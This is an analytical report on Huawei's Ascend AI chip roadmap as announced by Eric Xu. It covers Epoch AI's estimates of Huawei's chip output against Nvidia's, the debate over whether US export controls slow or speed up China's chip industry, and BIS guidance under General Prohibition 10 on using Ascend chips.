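# What Eric Xu's Ascend announcements imply for export controls and compute governance

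## What did Eric Xu announce, and what has Huawei delivered since?

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is a deputy chairman of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computer chips. In September 2025 he published the company's plans through 2028 for Ascend, its line of AI chips. In mid-2026 he told an interviewer that he was grateful to the United States for the pressure that had made China's chip industry grow. Both statements matter in the dispute over US export controls, which require a licence, often refused, to supply certain chips, chipmaking machines, memory or know-how to China. Supporters of tighter controls cite the weaknesses Xu concedes in Chinese manufacturing, while those who want looser controls point to his claim that US pressure made the industry grow. His plans also matter for compute governance, the idea of overseeing AI by tracking, allocating or restricting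 the computing power it uses, because such oversight is easier when only a few companies can make the chips.

### Chips, memory and the controls

A neural network is stored as large tables of numbers, called parameters, and AI chips train and run it by doing enormous numbers of multiplications and additions on them. Makers state a chip's speed in PFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations per second) or, for whole machines, in EFLOPS (a million trillion). A speed figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because a chip typically handles 8-bit numbers (FP8) twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers (FP4) twice as fast again, with some loss of precision.

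The parameters also have to reach the processor, which sits idle while it waits for data. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The amount of arithmetic a processor can do depends largely on its process node, or manufacturing generation. Newer nodes, which have smaller nanometre numbers in their names, fit more transistors into the same area.

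US controls cover each of these ingredients. On 16 May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of companies that US firms may not supply without a licence. According to TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*, the restrictions cut Huawei off from the overseas foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) it had relied on. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* notes that the controls also keep out Nvidia's best chips and the Dutch firm ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The controls have covered HBM since December 2024.

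### The roadmap of September 2025

For years Huawei said little in public about its AI chips. Sun (2025) counts more than 2,000 days between the first Ascend chips, in 2018 and 2019, and Huawei's announcement of a plan for their successors. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) treats the change from secrecy to a published schedule as a strategic shift in itself.

Eric Xu spoke on 18 September 2025 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. His speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), began with five points he had made there a year earlier. He said that progress in AI depends on a sustainable supply of computing power, that mainland China will lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", and that a sustainable supply can therefore come only from the nodes China can actually use. He added that AI has become the main source of demand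 for computing, which is changing how engineers build computers, and that Huawei's answer is a new architecture that joins many chips into one machine. The argument depends on the admission about process nodes, because a company that expected to have the best nodes soon would have much less reason to redesign everything else.

Xu then promised a new generation every year, each with double the computing power of the last. The first generation, the 950 series, comes in two versions built around the same processor. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and for "prefill", when a language model reads the user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic, so the chip can use cheaper memory. The 950DT is for training and for "decode", when the model writes its answer piece by piece and must fetch its parameters repeatedly. Both use Huawei's own HBM, called HiBL 1.0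 and HiZQ 2.0. Xu did not name the factories or the process node.

| Chip | Date promised in 2025 | FP8 compute | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | HiBL 1.0 | – | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 2.2 TB/s |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | – | at least 1.5 times the 960's | 4 TB/s |

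The 960's memory figures are based on Xu's statement that it doubles the 950DT. Its chip-to-chip bandwidth is the total he gave for a whole machine divided by the number of chips in it.

The 950's compute is a smaller advance than it looks, because its 1 PFLOPS is an 8-bit figure. Chips usually run half as fast in 16-bit, so the 950 would do about 0.5 PFLOPS, less than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei's 2025 machine joined 384 910C chips for a total of 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit, or about 0.78 PFLOPS each. The 950's gains are in its new number formats, its memory and, above all, the links between chips.

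### Many weaker chips in one machine

The largest models do not fit into the memory of a single chip, so engineers split them across many. At each step the chips must exchange intermediate results, and some have to wait for others. If the links between them are slow, each added chip increases the waiting, and past a certain size, enlarging the cluster improves performance little.

*华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports the keynote that David Wang (Wang Tao), another deputy chairman, gave at Huawei Connect a year after Xu's. Wang said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips housed in conventional servers. In a simulation by one of Huawei's laboratories, the share of the chips' rated speed that goes to useful work rose 2.75-fold when the same number of chips were grouped in units of about 4,000 instead of servers of eight. This is a vendor's simulation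 of its own product, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

Huawei (2025) calls such a unit a SuperPoD and defines it as a single logical machine made up of many physical ones. A SuperCluster is many SuperPoDs joined together. Xu described two obstacles to building them large. The first was cabling, because copper carries enough data but can link two cabinets at most, while optical cable reaches further but fails too often. The second was delay. With existing technology, a signal between chips in different cabinets took about 3 microseconds, which was too slow for the design. Huawei's remedy is redesigned optical parts and a protocol called UnifiedBus, which by Xu's figures cut the delay to 2.1 microseconds over more than 200 metres. Huawei began work on the protocol in 2019, the year of the Entity List decision. Xu said the company chose to combine chips because "we don't have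 access to advanced process nodes".

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD was to be the first large product of this approach, with 8,192 950DT chips. At 1 PFLOPS each, the chips would provide about 8 EFLOPS in FP8. Xu said the machine would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, the system Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026.

The multiplication is correct, but the two machines differ greatly in size. Huawei's fills 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres of floor. Nvidia's is a single rack of 72 chip packages with two processors each, which is where the 144 in its name comes from. If 8.19 EFLOPS is 6.7 times the rack's total, the rack delivers about 1.2 EFLOPS, or about 17 PFLOPS per package. The 950DT delivers 1 PFLOPS, so each Nvidia package provides about 17 times as much compute, or about 8.5 times as much per processor if the two are counted separately, as Xu did.

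Huawei is far behind Nvidia in what one chip can calculate but fairly close in how fast chips exchange data, which is roughly what one would expect of a telecommunications company without access to the best factories. Xu claimed a total interconnect bandwidth of 16.3 PB/s, 62 times that of the NVL144. Per package, this works out to about 3.7 TB/s for Nvidia and 2 TB/s for the 950DT, a difference of less than a factor of two. In a September 2026 question-and-answer session, published in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), Xu said that Nvidia's current system moves 1.8 TB/s inside a rack but only 0.2 TB/s between racks, where UnifiedBus manages up to 0.8 TB/s.

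Xu's claim about the Atlas 950 SuperCluster also implies that Huawei's individual chips are comparatively weak. He said the cluster would link 64 SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips in all, and would exceed Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, with 2.5 times as many processors and 1.3 times the computing power. By those figures, each Huawei chip in late 2026 would have about half the computing power of the average chip xAI was already running in 2025. The implied figure for xAI's chips, 1.9 PFLOPS in FP8, is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

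The strategy could still work despite this, since a customer who needs 8 EFLOPS may not care how many machines it takes. But because its chips are weaker, Huawei must make, house and power many times more of them for the same result. Power may be the smaller problem. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told reporters at the same session that about 200,000 chips on one site was a relatively conservative number, given what China's grid can deliver to a single campus. The supply of chips is the harder limit, as Xu himself has said.

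### What had arrived by late 2026

In a keynote on 17 September 2026, Wang announced that the 960 would now come in two versions, both ahead of schedule. The 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The 970 would follow in 2028 and a new chip, the 980, in 2029. A Huawei slide from April, about five months before the keynote, still listed the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026).

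Xu had promised the 950DT, the 960DT's predecessor, for the fourth quarter of 2026. On the day of Wang's speech, Xu told reporters that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing and that volume supply would start at the end of the year or early in the next. As of early December 2026 the chip is not yet late, but Xu's forecast leaves room for a slip into 2027. If the schedules for both chips hold, the 960DT will be ready within about a quarter of the 950DT becoming available in volume. The 950DT would then be Huawei's best training chip only very briefly, so it is more likely that Wang used "ready" to mean something well short of volume supply.

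Wang also said that 950 SuperPoDs were already in commercial use at scale, which seems to conflict with Xu's remark about testing. The machines in use most likely contain the 950PR, which Xu had offered in SuperPoD servers from the start. Xu said in September that this chip had reached the market first, mainly for running models, and that the quantity available was not very large.

The machines are smaller than the 8,192-chip 950 SuperPoD and 15,488-chip 960 SuperPoD that Xu promised. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the maximum as 1,024 chips for the 950 and 4,096 for the 960 model that Wang unveiled. At 1,024 chips, the 950 SuperPoD delivers about 1 EFLOPS in FP8, somewhat less than the single Nvidia rack it was supposed to beat by a factor of 6.7.

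In its September press release, Huawei (2026) rates the newer machine, sold as the Atlas 960E, at 8 EFLOPS in FP8 from 4,096 chips. That is 2 PFLOPS per chip, the figure Xu had given for the 960. The total matches what he had promised from the full-size 950 SuperPoD by the end of 2026. On paper, then, the chip meets its original specification ahead of schedule, but the machine has about a quarter of the planned number of chips.

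It is unclear whether the larger versions exist. Neither Wang nor Xu, in their reported remarks, mentioned an 8,192-chip SuperPoD in service or gave a new date for the 15,488-chip one. The "E" in the product's name may leave room for a larger version. Meanwhile, Huawei has shifted its claims about size from the SuperPoD to the cluster. Xu said that a cluster of 256,000 chips was being installed and tested, about half the size of the SuperCluster he had announced for the fourth quarter. According to the press release, a 960E cluster can have up to 512,000 chips, or a million with a different wiring scheme. The size of a single SuperPoD matters less if UnifiedBus lets a whole cluster behave as one computer, as Huawei maintains, but that cannot be confirmed from a cluster still in testing.

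Huawei has most clearly delivered the 910C, the generation that preceded the roadmap, which Chinese customers now have in quantity. It had installed more than 300 SuperPoDs with the 910C by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. At 384 chips each, 1,000 SuperPoDs would contain 384,000 chips, though 384 is the maximum and analysts disagree about Huawei's total output. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), reported in September that training AI models in China still often relies on US chips.

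Xu expects this to change in 2027, when he thinks a large amount of training will run on the 950DT. He said this depends more on how much Huawei can supply than on how hard it courts model developers. He estimates that supply and demand will balance around 2029 worldwide, and perhaps later in mainland China. Until then, Huawei has almost nothing to spare for buyers abroad. He also said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to the data Huawei could collect, but granted that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. 华商韬略's *疯了！美国又猛推华为一把* (2026) quotes figures from the research firm IDC that still put Nvidia ahead in the first half of 2026, with 34% of shipments to Huawei's 28%.

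### The remark of thanks

Xu's most quoted sentence reached English readers second-hand. TechRadar took it from a Chinese text on the platform Weixin and published it in early June 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* took it from the website Huawei Central. Xu was answering a question about LogicFolding, a way of arranging a chip's circuits that Huawei presented as a partial substitute for newer process nodes. Huawei announced the "Tau law", its proposed successor to Moore's law, on 25 May, according to 重庆商报's *高端光刻机没用了？* (2026), and the interview seems to date from the days after. Xu was deputy chairman and rotating chairman, though some headlines call him simply "Huawei's chairman". Huawei gives the rotating title to more than one of its leaders, and Wang also held it that September.

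The two translations of Xu's remarks differ slightly. Tom's Hardware quotes Xu as saying that without American pressure "we wouldn't have done something like this", while in TechRadar's version Huawei "wouldn't have been able to" do it. The first makes more sense, because sanctions can give a company a reason to redesign its chips but not the ability to do so. In the Tom's Hardware version, Xu also says he is "grateful to the US" for enabling the country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow. Both versions have him saying that momentum is now very good and that everyone supports the effort. TechRadar adds that Xu took no pleasure in Huawei's having to work on chip production, where it remains some years behind, and that he acknowledged continuing limits in advanced manufacturing.

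Xu's thanks should be read with caution. It was a wry remark by an executive with products to sell, made to a Chinese audience that would enjoy it, and Huawei has every reason to present the harm it survived as a benefit. In September Xu explained the same idea more plainly. He told reporters that China would not accept a future in which others decide whether it may buy chips, and that people who use a less advanced chip with an assured supply don't have to worry every day. In his view, full self-sufficiency along the whole chain of production was bound to come sooner or later.

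At that same session, according to the transcript and summary in 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*, Xu said that the level of domestic manufacturing still limits each Ascend chip. A supporter of tighter controls can fairly quote this, along with the "relatively long time" in his keynote, as evidence that more than seven years after the Entity List decision, Huawei's own deputy chairman describes a lag and expects it to last. A supporter of looser controls can as fairly quote him on what the lag produced, namely a protocol begun in 2019, memory of Huawei's own design and a home market that buys every chip the company can make. How much computing power the workaround yields depends on how many chips Huawei can manufacture, and Xu has given no figure for that.

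## Do the announcements show that export controls slow China or speed it up?

People who cite Xu often talk past one another because the debate mixes three claims. The first is that export controls leave China with less computing power today than it would otherwise have. The second is that they make China build up its own chip industry faster. The third is about whether, by some later date, China will have more or less computing power than if the United States had never imposed controls. Xu's thanks are relevant only to the second claim. Controls may well speed up the industry's growth and still leave China short of chips.

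### The argument that controls help Huawei

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a report in October 2025 on how export controls had helped Huawei and hurt US firms. The argument is that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, and the money pays for Huawei's research instead of Nvidia's. According to ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026), the news site WebProNews cited the October report when it covered Xu's remark.

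Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the argument's best-known advocate. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) traces his case to an earnings call on 28 May 2025. On that call, he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, called it "effectively closed" to American firms, and said the restrictions helped Chinese competitors at the expense of US companies. On 1 December 2026, in prepared remarks for an interview with two House committees, he argued that restricting US suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build up its scale, technologies and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he added, referring to the mobile-network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

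Two days later, Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was milder. It mentioned neither Huawei nor 5G and kept only the principle that America benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. By then Nvidia had promised to support efforts in Congress to limit which chips may go to countries of concern, and in what quantities. Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) called this a pivot. The change may reflect the occasion more than a new view, since senators were asking how Nvidia chips had reached China illegally.

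Huang would profit directly from access to a market he values at $50 billion, and Xu also has chips to sell. Each has a commercial reason to say that controls have failed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem coming from two competitors. Supporters of controls have interests too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". His company competes with Chinese developers who would use those chips.

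Huang's $50 billion is also evidence that export controls slow China, because it roughly measures the computing power that China is not buying. It would pay for 1.25 million of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each. Even if half the money went on servers and networks, the rest would buy more computing power than that of all the Ascend chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

### What memory allows Huawei to make

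Outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output, and the most detailed estimate comes from a 2026 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch assumes that the supply of memory determines how many chips Huawei can finish. It adds up the memory from each source, calculates how many chips that would supply, and converts the total into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, based on its on-paper specifications.

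Epoch converts a chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its FP8 speed by the H100's 1.979 PFLOPS. The 950 runs at 1 PFLOPS, so it counts as 0.505 of an H100. The older 910C has no native FP8 mode, so Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead, and the 910C gets a higher value of about 0.79.

In the last months of 2024, before the controls on HBM took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 GB each. Epoch assumes that 80% of this stockpile, or about 166 million GB, went to Huawei. Huawei's production of 910Bs and 910Cs up to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million GB, allowing for a fifth of the chips failing in packaging. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 because Huawei could use memory smuggled in 2025 in place of some of the stockpile.

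| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory slower than HBM (probable) | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty. The total of 1.5 million Huawei chips matches what the company expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites. The split between chip types is less certain. The smuggling estimate is weaker still, because Epoch infers it from unusual jumps in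 the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and it calls the result highly speculative.

The Atlas 950 SuperCluster that Xu announced needs more than 520,000 950DT chips. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so one full-size cluster would take more than a year and a half of output at that rate. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes a version of the chip with 96 GB of memory. If each chip had the 144 GB that Xu announced, the same memory supply would be enough for only about 213,000 chips. The 256,000-chip cluster that Xu described in September 2026 is much closer to what Huawei could supply, though he did not give memory as the reason for the smaller size.

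### Beyond 2026

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT, the largest. Epoch's CXMT figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects the company to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million that year, so Huawei's share would stay at around 1%.

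The gap comes mostly from memory in 2026, but by 2028 computing power per gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but newer Nvidia chips raise the gap in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. More memory alone would therefore not close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

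In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China's capacity to make HBM grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That share is still small, but Huawei would be making at least half as much computing power in a year as Nvidia makes in 2026. The calculation is rough and rests on guessed specifications for the 980.

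The 1% forecast leaves out smuggled HBM and the slower memory in the 950PR, which Epoch expects to make up half of all Ascends in 2026. Epoch saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips would use this slower memory, but it published the study before the September keynote, in which Wang announced a 960PR. If the 960PR also does without HBM, Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 could be well above the forecast.

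Wang's earlier date for the 960 matters less for total output. The 960 has twice the computing power and twice the memory of the 950DT, so a given supply of HBM yields the same amount of computing power in either chip. The new date does affect another of Epoch's headline figures, that an Nvidia chip will be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. The ratio would be about 9 against a 960 available early that year.

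H100-equivalents also leave out software and the links between chips. Epoch thinks the measure overstates Huawei's position, because CANN, its software for programming Ascends, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, with 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone. Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia also understates China's computing power. Epoch puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing output at about 80%, so all Chinese designers together would produce roughly 5% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Huang acknowledged to the Senate committee that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). These adjustments don't come close to closing a 25-fold gap, and the claim that China has less computing power now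 because of the controls is well supported.

### Foreign parts in Huawei's chips

Huawei's record so far is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do. The thousand SuperPoDs it has installed use the 910C chip. Engineers who took apart a 910C found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch reports that Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo.

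The 910C poses problems for both sides of this debate. It uses Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory, so it does not prove that sanctions created a self-sufficient industry. It also shows that the controls leaked badly and that China had time to stockpile HBM before the rules on it took effect. In the estimate for 2026, chips with foreign memory still supply about 43% of Huawei's computing power. Most of that share will have to come from chips with Chinese memory in 2027 just to keep total output level.

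### Protected customers and scarce components

Huang's argument is about sales of finished chips. Banning these sales removes Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market. Controls on HBM and chipmaking machines instead limit what Huawei can make for that market. A person can consistently think the ban on finished chips is a mistake and the controls on HBM and machines are a success, or support both.

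The extra customers help Huawei less while it is short of chips, which Xu says it will be until around 2029. Until then, another Chinese customer turned away from Nvidia mostly adds to the orders Huawei can't yet fill. Protection could still raise output indirectly, because reliable demand makes it safer for CXMT and others to invest in new factories. If Xu is right about 2029, the protected market will matter more after that, when Huawei has to compete for buyers.

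Chinese restrictions, as well as US export controls, probably protect this market. In 2026, Nvidia held US licences to sell the H200, an older chip, to Chinese customers. According to its quarterly filing, Chinese restrictions kept it from selling the full number of chips the licences covered, and shipments to China came to less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Beijing might have been more open to Nvidia's chips if the United States had never cut off supplies, but looser US rules today would not necessarily win back the customers Huang wants.

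The best evidence that controls help Huawei comes from Epoch and concerns software. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies kept pushing its chips to their limits and exposing faults. Export controls now send more Chinese work to Ascend, which could improve Huawei's CANN software in the same way. So far the effect is small. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

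### The technology behind the thanks

Xu gave his thanks in an answer about LogicFolding, so the technique is a fair test of whether pressure speeds up innovation. LogicFolding stacks two layers of logic and joins their copper pads, a process called hybrid bonding. This fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area without shrinking them. Huawei's roadmap for its phone chips goes from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, when the first folded chip appears, and 292 million in 2030. For 2031 Huawei plans 400 million, which it equates with a 1.4 nm process.

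Large AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. Epoch supposes that 70% of phone-sized dies have no fatal defect. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies near the maximum printable size would have none. A stack works only if both of its dies do, so about half of the phone-sized stacks would work, compared with roughly 1% of the large ones, before counting bonding failures. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030, eleven years after the Entity List decision.

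Sanctions probably gave Huawei a stronger reason to stack its chips. They also steered Chinese firms' spending toward hybrid-bonding tools, since most of these fall outside US controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic too, without sanctions pushing it to, in its Feynman chips in 2028 on a 1.6 nm-class process. Without sanctions, Huawei might well have stacked its chips anyway, and with better transistors.

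### What would have happened without controls

China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made domestic production a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Huawei released its first Ascend chip and the first version of CANN in 2018, before the Entity List decision. The controls can therefore account for at most part of the industry's growth, and nobody can directly observe how much.

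The controls have probably affected companies differently, plausibly hurting Huawei's products while helping its Chinese suppliers. With continued access to TSMC, Huawei would almost certainly be selling faster chips. But SMIC, the Chinese foundry expected to make most of the 950's dies, would have had to compete with TSMC for Huawei's orders, and CXMT's HBM would have had to compete with better Korean memory. Xu's wording fits this account, since he gave thanks for the growth of the country's semiconductor industry chain.

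Export controls look unlikely to have increased China's computing power by 2030, unless Beijing would have kept foreign chips out regardless. To do so, the extra chips China makes because of the controls would have to provide more computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, than the foreign chips it would otherwise have bought. Even in Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei's entire 2030 output equals 12–18% of Nvidia's for 2028, and Chinese buyers could plausibly have bought that share under free trade. Huawei would also have made some of its chips without the controls. The argument that the controls backfire is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese memory may be plentiful and LogicFolding may work on large chips. It is stronger still if the worry is losing influence over what China builds, because a country that makes its own chips is harder to cut off, even if those chips are slower.

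## What do US rules say about using Ascend chips and supplying China?

US export controls apply to Huawei's chips as well as to the American chips China wants to buy. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, warned companies worldwide that using an Ascend chip could break US law, which discourages them from buying Huawei's chips. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips by limiting how much computing power they can rent from data centres outside the United States.

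### How using a Chinese chip can break US law

It may seem odd that US law should apply to a chip that a Chinese company designed and a Chinese factory made. The argument in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) has four steps:

1. US rules cover some goods made abroad with American software, technology or machines. BIS thinks that every advanced chip from a Chinese designer probably qualifies, wherever the factory is, because either the designer or the factory will have relied on such tools.
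2. The designer of such a chip probably needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, Huawei among them, can also trigger a licence requirement.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, someone probably broke US rules in making the chip.
4. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) forbids anyone who knows of a violation to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service the item concerned.

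The fourth step depends on what counts as "knowledge" of a violation. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that under the regulations, a person who is aware of a high probability of a violation has knowledge of it. In its guidance, BIS says the probability is high, which gives the industry the knowledge that makes further dealings illegal.

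A buyer can rebut the presumption by showing that BIS authorised both the transfer of the design and the return of the chips. BIS tells companies to confirm this with their supplier before they do anything with the chips. Few Ascend buyers are likely to get that confirmation, given how tightly the US restricts Huawei. Penalties for breaking the rules can include fines, imprisonment and loss of the right to receive US exports.

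The guidance names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but the list is not exhaustive. BIS says it will not take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do, for example by taking it apart.

### "Anywhere in the world"

The press release that accompanied the guidance went further, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported that day. BIS deleted the phrase within days but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

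The deletion changed the tone more than the law, because the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" and its argument depends on how the chip was made rather than where its user is. The more important difference is that the press release treated any use as a violation, while the guidance warns that use "risks violating" the rules. The guidance's wording is easier to defend, since BIS has not examined the history of each chip.

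China objected to both. On 21 May 2025 a spokesperson for its commerce ministry said that anyone who implements the US measures, or helps to, may be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law and "must bear corresponding legal responsibilities". Export Compliance Daily notes that this law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions. A company that does business in both countries risks punishment in the United States if it uses Ascend chips, and in China if it refuses them to comply with the US rules. The Chinese threat is probably easier to avoid, because a company can choose another chip without saying why.

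### How far the prohibition extends

For most of its history, GP10 served a narrower purpose. According to Lichtenbaum, it typically came up when a company discovered it had exported something illegally and reported itself. The company then could not deal with the item again until BIS gave permission.

BIS began to use the prohibition more aggressively after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of US controls, and the list eventually grew to hundreds of planes. Anyone who serviced a listed plane could no longer claim not to know about the apparent violation. Lichtenbaum sees the same logic in the Ascend guidance.

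The aircraft precedent is an imperfect fit for chips. BIS listed individual aircraft and could cite a flight each had made, whereas for chips it names whole models and infers a violation from how the industry works. That inference is strong for the 910C because it contains illicitly bought TSMC silicon. For a chip made in a Chinese factory, the inference depends on the use of American tools in the factory or in the chip's design.

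Lichtenbaum is mainly concerned about how wide a range of activities BIS wants to cover. In meetings with industry groups, BIS officials said they would treat most activities connected with an advanced Chinese chip as raising a GP10 issue. Their example was a company supplying any part that someone else will build into a server containing an Ascend chip. They also said that updating software that supports the chip counts as servicing it.

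Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for BIS's interpretation unclear. GP10 forbids dealing in the item involved in the violation, and here that item is the chip. A company that sells a power supply to a server maker is arguably not using or servicing an Ascend. BIS's case seems stronger for software, because an update that keeps a chip working is at least close to the ordinary meaning of servicing it. Lichtenbaum asked BIS to put its interpretation and reasoning in an official document. Until it does, cautious suppliers have reason to check whether their customers use Ascends, even where a court might find that the law doesn't require it.

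### The 950 and Huawei's overseas cloud

BIS wrote its list four months before Xu announced the 950 series, so the 950 is not on it. That offers users little protection, because the guidance applies to any Chinese chip above the performance limits of export category 3A090. The main limit is on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in its number format. At 1 PFLOPS in FP8, the 950 has a TPP of 1,000 times 8, or 8,000. The category starts at 4,800 for chips meant for data centres, and lower for some denser designs.

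The remaining question is whether American technology went into making the 950. SMIC, which is expected to be its main foundry, has American machines in its factories, so the presumption looks sound for now. It would weaken if Huawei and its suppliers replaced all the relevant American software and equipment. The US claim to authority over Ascends therefore depends partly on China not becoming self-sufficient, though Xu considers self-sufficiency inevitable.

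Meanwhile, Huawei is looking for customers abroad. In June 2026, the head of its cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September, Huawei Cloud's chief executive, Zhou Yuefeng, promised to rent out clusters of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips in China from 30 September and worldwide from 30 November (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*).

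Huawei kept to the schedule and made the service commercially available to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the platform can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports strong demand in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. Xu attributes this partly to customers who want more than one supplier of AI infrastructure. Russia could also benefit, because sanctions prevent it from getting AI chips from the United States.

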